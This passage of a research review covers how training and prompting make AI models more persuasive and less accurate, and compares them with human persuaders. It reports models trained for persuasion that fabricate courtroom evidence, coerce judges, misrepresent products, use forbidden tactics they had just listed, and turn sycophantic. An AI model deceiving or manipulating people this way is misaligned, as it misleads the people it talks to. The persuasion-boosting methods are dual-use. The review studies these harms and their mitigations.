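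| Task and model | Win rate after RFT / TFB | Flagged before | Flagged after RFT | Flagged after TFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.1% / 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57%) | 1.27% (+40%) |
| Sales, Llama | 56.3% / 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.41% (+6%) | 2.60% (+14%) |
| Elections, Qwen | 52.4% / 53.0% | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22%) | 7.23% (+27%) |
| Elections, Llama | 54.2% / 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26%) | 6.41% (+26%) |
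| Social media, Qwen | 55.4% / 57.5% | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139%) | 4.79% (+189%) |
| Social media, Llama | 52.8% / 52.4% | 7.78% | 6.64% (−15%) | 5.53% (−29%) |

The relative increases make the change look larger than it was. With 1,024 products in the test, Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation means about 15 misleading pitches instead of 9. The same training left Qwen's win rate at 50.1%, so the extra misrepresentation came with almost no gain in sales. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods, and its election figures come from different models.

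The phone-case arithmetic predicts small rises for a short training run. El and Zou made a single pass through 1,024 training examples, which is roughly one round in the phone-case example. Qwen's social media posts changed most, and the invented figures in them almost tripled under text feedback. One post put the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan at 80 instead of the 78 in the article.

Llama's posts, by contrast, won more likes while containing fewer invented figures, so gains in likes do not always come from inventing numbers. Llama also started with by far the highest rate of invented figures on this task, so its rate had more room to fall.

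The disinformation check was crude because it only tested whether a message contained a number missing from the source. It would flag a true figure from elsewhere and miss a lie without numbers. El and Zou compared 20 of its verdicts on each task with human judgements, and 18 matched, as did 18 of 20 for misrepresentation. This agreement is reassuring about clear cases but less so about rates near 1%, because a judge that wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred could produce all of Qwen's starting figure.

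When El and Zou replaced the biographies with simple profiles of age, sex, education, income and place of residence, win rates rose again. Misrepresentation in sales increased by 18% on average, and populist language in speeches increased by 19%, compared with about 10% for the first audience. But election disinformation did not change on average and posts encouraging dangerous behaviour became slightly rarer, so the harm evidently depends on the audience.

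El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before text-feedback training and one after. The participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), very close to the 55.9% preference rate among simulated shoppers. El and Zou treated every comparison as independent, although the same people and products recurred, so the result is less certain than their calculation implies. The participants also did not have the products, so they could not respond to a false description by returning the product.

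### A courtroom game

Invented evidence is easier to detect when a model works from a fixed list of facts. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) built a game from 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a numbered list of the evidence. It has three rounds to convince a second model, playing the judge, that the defendant is guilty, and is told to be honest about what it presents.

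After every round the judge gives a probability of guilt from 0 to 1. The prosecutor's reward is

reward = final belief − initial belief

plus a small bonus for using the right format. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 of the trials and tested them on the other 100. They used a neutral judge, who started at 0.5, and a stubborn one, who started at 0.1 and demanded overwhelming proof.

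With the stubborn judge, 100 training steps raised the average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The judge therefore ended with a belief of about 0.96, close to certainty. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. Training against the neutral judge led to fabrication in 73% of games, compared with nearly all games against the stubborn one.

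In one case about a stolen bag of clothes, tried before 1914, the trained prosecutor told the judge about a handwritten note and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was in the evidence. The prosecutor also said the evidence pushed the probability of guilt above 90%, which Wei and colleagues class as belief coercion because it dictates the judge's conclusion. They list 11 such "misaligned" strategies, including threats, false promises and misstating the rules of the trial. The list largely matches what El-Sayed and colleagues call manipulation. With training, the number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%.

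After training, the models also fabricated substantially more in two roles they had not been trained on, a seller inviting a buyer to view a house and a nutritionist advising a patient. The larger model's count of fabrications more than doubled.

Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 games to find out why fabrication increased, controlling for differences between the cases and between the prosecutors' models and instructions. Fabrication, distortion of real evidence and belief coercion were among the strategies most strongly associated with a high final belief. Logical argument was also associated with a high final belief, so training could have favoured honest methods, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones.

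A fabricated claim may be a deception or a mistake. Wei and colleagues extracted fabrications and asked the prosecutor models whether each one was a true fact about the case. In one version, the model saw only the case and the evidence. In the other, they put the model back in the middle of the trial, where the judge interrupted to ask the question and required a truthful answer.

The models judged some fabrications false and others true, so both explanations seem to apply. Fabrications from later in training were more blatant and easier to identify. But when models from different stages of training judged the same claims, those with more training made more errors, and all of them did worse in the middle of the trial. Training for persuasion seems to have made the models more likely to invent evidence and worse at recognising it. The test is indirect, though, because a model's answer to a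 later question doesn't show what produced the original claim.

The game rewarded lying unusually well. The judge's instructions said that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that whatever it revealed "is always true", so the judge had no reason to doubt a surveillance video from before the First World War, though a human juror would doubt it. The 0.86 therefore doesn't show how far these models could persuade a person, and they would be rewarded less for inventing claims if the listener checked them. A shopper who takes a product description on trust, however, is closer to the judge.

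An AI model also counted the fabrications. People who reviewed its verdicts on 30 games agreed with 95% of them. But those games came from models before persuasion training and from models with the penalties described below, so the review didn't cover the models that fabricated most.

Wei and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model with 14 billion parameters, but it may not hold for leading commercial models, which are more capable and go through more safety training. Those models might find honest arguments that work equally well, or falsehoods that are harder to spot. Wei and colleagues cite a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get lower prices from suppliers. The test shows that a leading model can behave this way, but not that training for persuasion was the cause. With real users, Meta's and OpenAI's far larger models became gushing and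 sycophantic, a milder fault than inventing evidence, but both companies were also rewarding other qualities, such as helpfulness and safety. Hackenburg and colleagues found a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy with human participants, so the link is not confined to simulations.

### Rewarding honest persuasion

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutor from using forbidden strategies. The simplest was a longer prompt that defined the 31 permitted strategies and the 11 forbidden ones. Before any training, it reduced the number of forbidden strategies per game by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger. Showing the models examples of prosecutions without forbidden strategies helped more. With 614 examples written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, the number fell by 45% in the smaller model and 16% in the larger.

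Neither held up once training for belief began. The models soon went back to forbidden strategies, although those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat more honest. Some models listed the forbidden strategies in their reasoning and then used them anyway.

Changing the reward worked better. Wei and colleagues had an AI read every game and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy it found. A prosecutor can gain at most 0.9 from the stubborn judge, so using three forbidden strategies cancels the largest possible gain. Combined with the longer prompt, 200 steps of this training cut the use of forbidden strategies by more than half in both models. When training started from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, the cuts were 72% and 61%.

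The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, perhaps partly because it counts the kinds of strategy used, not how often each is used. A prosecutor is penalised 0.3 for its first fabricated claim and nothing extra for the next five, so it has an incentive to stop fabricating altogether but none to fabricate less. Penalising each false claim would give it that incentive, though Wei and colleagues did not test this.

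Extra training taught the models to identify false claims almost perfectly, but they still used about as many forbidden strategies as before. The penalised models became more honest without getting much better at recognising fabrications. A company that improves its model's fact-checking should therefore not expect more truthful sales pitches.

The prosecutors gained less persuasive power when they were also trained to be honest. With penalties and the longer prompt, the shift in belief grew by 27% in the smaller model and 26% in the larger, compared with 76% and 132% after training on belief alone. GPT-5.4-mini's examples recovered part of the loss, especially for the larger model, whose shift grew by 49%. A seller that adopted such a penalty would have to pay for a judge to read its model's conversations during training and accept a smaller increase in sales. The judge would also have to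 notice subtler tactics, or the model might learn to use those instead, as the booking assistant did.

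## What makes a model persuasive

Besides rewarding a model for changing minds, a company or campaign could pay for a larger model, write better instructions or give the model information about the person it is talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues compared these options in experiments on British political issues, published in *Science* in December 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, and tested 19 models on 707 issues. The software chose the model, its instructions and any personal information at random, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each.

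| Change | Added persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, probably the same size | 3.5 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open-weight models | 2.3 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |
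| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

### Size and general training

The computing power needed to train a base model depends on how many parameters it has and how much text it learns from. Hackenburg and colleagues took ten base models with publicly available weights, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave them the same training in ordinary conversation. Any differences in persuasion then came mainly from the base models. The smallest moved opinions by 1.2 points, and the largest, trained with about 5,000 times as much computing power, moved them by 8.7. On average, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points, or 1.6 when the researchers included commercial models.

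Some of this gain probably comes from basic competence. More than 10% of people given the smallest model left before the second survey, compared with fewer than 3% for the largest, so the smallest may have been hard to talk to. Once a model is fluent, extra computing power may help less. Among commercial models, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase was only 0.3 points, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.2 to a gain of 1.9. Companies do not publish the size of these models, so this result relies on outside estimates.

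The developer's own post-training seems to matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok 3 (9.1), although those models had used an estimated 5 and 12 times as much computing power, respectively. The March version also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, and the two probably differ only in post-training. If the trend for size continued, a company would need more than 100 times as much computing power to get the same improvement from size alone.

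Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, so the comparison does not show which part of the training caused the difference or whether OpenAI was aiming for persuasion. An update meant to make an assistant more informative or pleasant could have made it more persuasive by accident.

### Picking the best of twelve replies

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained two versions of Llama, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, to persuade. In one method, the models learned to imitate successful conversations. The researchers ranked earlier conversations by how much people had changed their minds, after allowing for the issue, the person's starting view and their background. They then trained the models on 9,270 conversations from the top quarter. This added only 0.3 points, which could be chance. A large change of opinion can come from an unusually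 open-minded listener or an inconsistent answer, so many of the "successful" conversations may have contained ordinary arguments.

The other method was to let the reward model choose each reply. This model, a version of GPT-4o, had learned from both successes and failures. Besides the change in opinion, it learned to predict the person's next message, whether they gave the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they rated the conversation. These extra tasks helped stop it from memorising quirks of the training conversations. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 drafts (20 in the last experiment) under the same instructions, the reward model scored them, and the software sent the one with the highest score.

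An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose one in ten of a small model's drafts is strong and would move the listener by 1 point, while the others would move them by 0.2. If the software always sent the first draft, replies would move the listener by 0.28 points on average. With 12 independent drafts, the chance that at least one is strong is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, so a perfect judge would raise the average to 0.77 points. Even a judge that picked a strong draft in only half the cases where there was one would raise it to 0.49.

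A better model may gain much less. Suppose its strong drafts are worth 0.6 points and its ordinary ones 0.5. It starts well ahead, at 0.51 points per reply, but a perfect judge choosing among 12 drafts can raise that only to 0.57 because the drafts are so similar. Writing 20 drafts instead of 12 increases the chance of finding a strong one to 88%, but a strong draft is still worth only 0.1 points more than an ordinary one.

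The real results fit this pattern. The reward model added 2.3 points to the open-weight models' starting effect of 7.3, but only 0.6 points to the commercial models' 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that the commercial models' drafts varied less. They also think the method could work better if each draft followed a different strategy, such as telling a story or citing statistics.

The small Llama model gained the most from the reward model, which raised its effect by 51%, from 5.9 points to 9.0. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 in the same experiment, though the difference could be chance. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concluded that very small, widely available models can be made as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. Many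 small models run on a laptop, without the rules and monitoring that a company applies to its own chatbot. A campaign or foreign government could therefore use one without a large developer's permission.

But the reward model that judged the small model's drafts was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained and run through OpenAI's service. Its training data came from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI entirely would have to collect similar data and train an open-weight model to judge the drafts. The small model also matched only an older version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was still almost 3 points ahead, even without a reward model.

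### Facts, stories and listening

Changing the instructions costs almost nothing by comparison. Each model received one of eight sets of instructions. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as possible. The information prompt called for leading with evidence the user was unlikely to know, citing specific studies and avoiding emotional appeals. Others drew on techniques that human campaigners use. In deep canvassing, for example, the persuader asks about the other person's views and listens before making a case. Moral reframing connects the issue to values the person already holds.

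| Instructions | Effect compared with basic, all experiments | Effect compared with basic, last experiment | Claims per conversation, last experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.3 | +2.8 | 21.8 |
| Free choice of strategies | +1.4 | +1.9 | 12.4 |
| Debate | +1.3 | +1.2 | 12.8 |
| Basic | 0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| Social norms | 0.0 | −0.9 | 12.0 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 | 6.9 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 | 2.1 |
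| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 | 2.4 |

Across the experiments, the information prompt moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.3. Deep canvassing was the least persuasive. It may still work well when people use it, since they may seem more sincere when they listen. The chats also lasted at most ten turns, so a model that spent several asking questions had fewer turns left to argue.

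The last column of the table shows claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count these claims, and its counts for 198 messages correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims tended to produce larger changes of opinion. On average, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion, with a plausible range of 0.23 to 0.38. The researchers estimate that claim density accounts for 44% of the differences in persuasion between experimental conditions, or 75% among commercial models.

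This is strong evidence that telling a model to use information makes it more persuasive, because the software assigned the instructions at random. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims is the reason, because the information prompt may also have made the replies clearer, more confident or more specific, and any of these could change minds. To isolate the effect of the number of claims, a researcher would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. A later contest between AI and human experts came closer to this by slowing the AI to human speed.

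The 0.30-point figure is also a poor guide to what one more fact would achieve. In the last experiment, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt. At 0.30 points each, those claims would have added 5.2 points, but the actual gain was 2.8. The social norms prompt, which told models to emphasise how many other people agreed, produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but was slightly less persuasive. Facts about what other people think may be less convincing than facts about what a policy would do.

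Claim density explains little of the reward model's success. With the open-weight models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The reward model must mostly have selected replies that were better in other ways, perhaps because they used more relevant facts or answered the person's objection.

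Participants also rated how much they had learned. Across the eight prompts, these ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with persuasion, compared with 0.77 for the number of claims. Both estimates are rough because there were only eight prompts. People who have changed their minds may also be more inclined to report that they learned something. But the ratings fit the idea that a persuasive model gives people information that seems new and useful to them. Trust also matters. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT was 28% less effective at correcting Americans' economic misconceptions after a warning that it was biased against their party.

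### Conversations and messages

Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive in conversation than in a single message. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinions 2.9 and 3.6 points further, an increase of roughly half.

The model's ability to answer questions and objections could explain this advantage, but so could the amount of material. The average conversation lasted nine minutes, while most people can read a 200-word message in about one. A fairer comparison would give the second group an article as long as the conversation, with the same number of claims. The short message is still the right comparison for a campaign choosing between a leaflet and a chatbot, if people would spend nine minutes with the chatbot.

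Other research is less clear on whether interaction makes messages more persuasive. In two studies on controversial issues in the United States, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages, designed to make people think an issue through, were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025), which combines the results of earlier experiments, suggests only that conversations with several turns "may offer advantages" and recommends testing each use separately.

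The studies may disagree partly because they used interaction for different purposes. Argyle and colleagues used it to encourage people to reflect, which somewhat resembles deep canvassing, the least persuasive approach in the British experiments. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, most models used the extra turns to keep arguing. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differed in country, issues and models.

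### Knowing the listener

Many people worry that AI will persuade by tailoring its arguments to each individual (microtargeting). In the British experiments, about half of the models received personal information before the conversation. In the first experiment, this was the person's starting rating and their written explanation of it. Later experiments added age, gender, education, party, ideology, political knowledge, trust in AI and how strongly the person felt about the issue. The researchers also trained some models and the reward model to use this information.

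These methods added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and none added as much as 1 point. With so many participants, Hackenburg and colleagues could be fairly sure that the gain was real but small.

Tailoring can only help if different arguments work on different people. Suppose a campaign for a new railway has one argument about jobs and one about pollution. If the jobs argument moves everyone by 6 points and the pollution argument moves everyone by 4, the campaign should always use the jobs argument, and information about the listener doesn't help. If the numbers are reversed for half the public, using one argument for everyone moves opinions by 5 points on average, while giving each person the argument that works better on them moves opinions by 6. The small gain in the experiments suggests that people's responses to political arguments do not differ very much, or that the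 models were bad at predicting the differences.

The 0.43 points measure only part of a model's ability to adapt to a person. A model without personal information still reads what the person types and can drop an argument that isn't working. The comparison therefore shows only how much a profile adds at the start of a conversation in which the person will explain their views anyway.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), by contrast, calls personalisation "a decisive factor". It relies on *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 people debated GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it succeeded 64.4% of the time, and its odds of persuading someone were 81.2% higher than those of a human without such information. The two figures describe the same result, since odds of 64.4 to 35.6 are about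 1.81 to 1. But this compares GPT-4 with the information to humans without it, so it cannot show how much the information contributed.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised charity appeals raised more money than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to a different kind of person than the recipient consistently did worse than generic ones, probably because they seemed irrelevant. A company with an outdated or mistaken profile of a customer might therefore do better to use a generic appeal.

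Argyle and colleagues also found no clear advantage for customised political messages. This is consistent with the British result, because a small study would usually miss such a small effect. Judging from the margins of error in the British experiments, a study would need roughly 43,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. About 900 would be enough to detect the 3-point advantage of conversations over short messages, so sample size is a less convincing explanation for why Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for conversations.

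Personal information may have its main effects outside a single political conversation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) compared personalised and ordinary replies from nine models. When people described a moral conflict, seven of the models used significantly more validating language in their personalised replies, but none consistently changed how it assigned blame. Users might trust an assistant more if it sounds understanding, even if its judgement stays the same.

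*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who asked a model for advice every day for five days. One version remembered previous conversations, another used answers from a survey, and a third had no personal information. People with the personalised versions sought advice and shared information differently from the others. The study examined people's relationship with AI, not whether it changed their opinions. But an assistant that people consult more often, or about more personal matters, has more chances to influence them, even if personal information makes each argument only slightly stronger.

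### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. The average score was 77. For 198 messages, the ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. These messages all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the check did not cover the newer models that made the most claims.

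| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Reward model, open-weight models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating successful conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 points |
| Permission to invent facts, Llama with 405 billion parameters | −0.7 points (could be chance) | −2.5 points |

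The information prompt caused some of the largest drops in accuracy, even though it asked for strong evidence. The share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and from 82% to 72% for GPT-4.5 in the last experiment. One likely explanation is that a model can reliably recall only so many relevant facts, and starts to guess when it has to produce 25 claims instead of fewer than 10.

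Larger and newer models were not always more accurate. Among open-weight models with the same conversational training, accuracy rose with size. But more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims in the second experiment were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. The rate for GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points lower than GPT-4.5's. The newest models in these experiments date from spring 2025, and later ones may be better at producing many accurate facts.

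To estimate how persuasive a model could be if someone combined everything that works, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training, instructions and personal information looked most persuasive. These conversations moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims each, 30.0% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation. That is about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

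False claims may have made these conversations persuasive, or they may have been a side effect of making so many claims. To test this, the researchers told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to make up evidence whenever that would be more persuasive than the truth. The model was 2.5 points less accurate than with the ordinary information prompt, and no more persuasive.

This was a weak test, because the model hardly became less accurate. Information prompts in that experiment produced about nine claims per conversation, so a 2.5-point fall in accuracy means roughly one extra false claim for every four conversations. Lies that rare would barely change the average persuasive effect, even if each one were very effective. Permission to lie did not make this model more persuasive, but lies may still be persuasive.

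A second analysis points the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues compared all the experimental conditions and found that, after allowing for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims were never associated with more persuasion. In the last experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with almost none. The conditions differed in many other ways, so these figures don't measure the effects of individual claims, but they give no sign that the persuasion came from false claims.

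Fabrication was associated with success in the courtroom game, but the judge there had instructions to believe the prosecutor. Participants in the British experiments had no such instructions and often had their own knowledge of issues such as hospital waiting times or rents.

If inaccuracy is mostly a side effect, a persuader could remove many of the false claims without losing much influence. The models that learned from successful conversations became 4.9 points more accurate and no less persuasive, so greater accuracy does not always reduce persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test a model that checked its claims before sending them. Such checks would take time and money, and a campaign that measures only changes of opinion would see no benefit from them.

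## How AI compares with human persuaders and political advertising

A campaign or charity considering a persuasive model needs to know whether the model would do better than its existing canvassers, leaflets and video ads. Comparing the model with a control group, as the British experiments did, doesn't show this. Other researchers have compared models with people directly. Early studies found the two about equally persuasive, while the experiments of 2025 and 2026 mostly favoured AI.

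### Early comparisons

Some of the first tests used single written messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments from late 2022 that compared messages written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with messages written by members of the public. The models' messages raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points out of 100, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For an assault weapons ban, the increases were 1.8 points with the models' messages and 2.4 with the human ones. Both differences between the models' and human messages could be due to chance. About 94% of the people who read the models' messages thought a human had written them.

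*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* compared GPT-4 with people in live debates. Participants spent ten minutes arguing an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, against GPT-4 or another person. Without personal information about its opponent, GPT-4 had 22% higher odds of winning agreement than a person, but the plausible range was from 16% lower to 77% higher. GPT-4 did clearly better than people only when it had that information.

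The paper originally reported that the information itself made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation error in September 2026 (*Author Correction*, 2026). They still estimate that the information raised GPT-4's odds by 49%, but this could be due to chance. Their instructions also limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it wrote less than its human opponents. It was still at least as persuasive as they were, without the advantage later models had of writing more.

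The human debaters had no financial stake in the result. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people to persuade. Quiz takers answered ten questions with two options each and earned rewards for correct answers. A persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

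Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the answer a human argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead over human persuaders was 3.5 points when arguing for the right answer and 10.3 points when arguing for the wrong one. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 35% of the time when a human argued for it and 46% of the time when Claude did.

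Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the last. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, so quiz takers may have learned to distrust it. The human persuaders' success rate stayed level. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive overall than people were, though it misled quiz takers more often. That comparison is weaker because Liu and colleagues took the human figures from the first experiment.

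Experienced debaters gave a model a closer contest. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters won 51.2% of 100 debates against 20 of them and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. Independent raters chose the winners by judging the quality of the debating, which can differ from how much it changes minds.

### Why the average was close to zero

In December 2025, *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* combined 12 estimates from seven studies, including those of the policy messages, the GPT-4 debates and the quiz. The average difference between AI and people was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation of opinions is 25 points, this difference is half a point.

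The estimates behind this average varied widely, and about 76% of the variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. "Human persuasion" meant a paragraph by a volunteer in one study, a paid rival in another and a campaign advertisement in a third. A model could be more persuasive than the volunteer and less persuasive than the advertisement, and the average would be near zero.

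*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* tested whether the model, the topic and the use of conversation explained why results varied between studies. None of these factors had a clear effect alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the variation, and conversations favoured AI by 0.49 standard deviations more than single messages did.

But this analysis fits six numbers to 12 estimates, and the authors warn that it may overfit to quirks of these particular studies. The features also overlap. Every GPT-3 study used single messages and every Claude study used conversations, so the analysis can hardly separate the effect of the model from that of the format. It even implies that GPT-3 models did better against people than GPT-4 models, once format and subject are taken into account. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before the models in the next two experiments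 had been tested against people.

### A contest with debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a contest that gave human persuaders more help than any earlier study had. Listeners were recruited through Prolific and paid about £12 an hour. Each discussed one of ten positions on British policy live with either a human persuader or an AI model, without being told which. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, all using the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in the 2025 experiments.

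| Human persuaders | Who they were | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 ordinary Prolific participants | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 people who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 56 elite debaters, including competitors from world championships | 4.6 |
| Canvassers | 19 professionals from a British fundraising firm | 5.9 |

The tournament winners got their practice in the tournament itself, where they learned only whether they had reached the next round. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and could earn £1,000 bonuses. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, competed for the same prizes as the tournament winners and received the issues a week ahead. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations on the job.

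Despite that experience, the canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, compared with about 12.8 for AI in the same study. Canvassers normally talk to people in person, so having to type may have disadvantaged them more than it did the debaters.

AI also persuaded more people to switch sides. Among listeners who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group of persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found no individual human who was more persuasive than AI, and they estimate that persuaders within the same group differed little in persuasiveness. They also found that AI raised more money for charity than canvassers did, and that its lead in changing opinions was much smaller but still detectable months later.

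The human persuaders' choice of technique does not seem to explain why AI was more persuasive. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or open questions instead of facts. Those conversations were 6.0 points less persuasive than AI's and no more persuasive than the humans' fact-based ones.

### Why AI won

The researchers then tested whether better training would help the debaters match the AI. They gave 43 debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what AI would have written at key moments. In the same experiment, they limited the AI models to roughly the debaters' speed and message length in some conversations.

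Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so Hackenburg and colleagues corrected the word limit every day:

next target = (debaters' average − p × model's average so far) ÷ (1 − p)

where p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. The debaters' target average was 51 words per message. If a model had averaged 60 words halfway through, its target for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words. The method matched the average length but not the length of each message.

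| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | 0 |

These figures compare each group only with unrestricted AI in the same experiment, so the debaters' gap differs from the 4.6 points in the first table. Coached debaters were still less persuasive than unrestricted AI, but they matched the restricted version. Coaching may have helped a little, though the debaters' scores before and after coaching come from separate experiments.

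Over six messages, unrestricted AI wrote about 1,760 words and an uncoached debater about 320. The restriction also cut AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Listeners seem to have noticed the missing information most. Their ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by 6 to 7 points.

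Hackenburg and colleagues found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After allowing for the number of claims, they found no clear difference between AI and people. The number of claims also predicted success better than the number of words, so padding a message would probably not have helped.

Each extra claim seems to add less persuasive effect than the one before. The restriction removed 25 claims and reduced AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points. That is about 0.17 points per claim, little more than half the 0.30 points in the 2025 experiments. The researchers' analysis uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 10 to 20 claims is associated with the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

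The experiment shows that speed and length together gave AI its lead over coached debaters. It does not show which mattered more, or whether the claims were responsible, because the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims at once. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Listeners might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. Fast, long messages may leave them less time to think of objections.

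If listeners need only one argument that suits them, a campaign could persuade them as well with three claims as with 37, provided its model found that argument quickly. If they are responding to the length of the list, weak claims would help as much as strong ones. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by varying the quality of the claims while keeping their number the same.

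Confident wording may be another reason Claude was more persuasive than people in the quiz study. Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders, and Liu and colleagues found that these words partly accounted for its advantage. DeepSeek used them even more often but was less persuasive than Claude. In the later contest, AI used fewer such words than people did and still won, so confident wording cannot explain its advantage there.

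### AI and campaign advertisements

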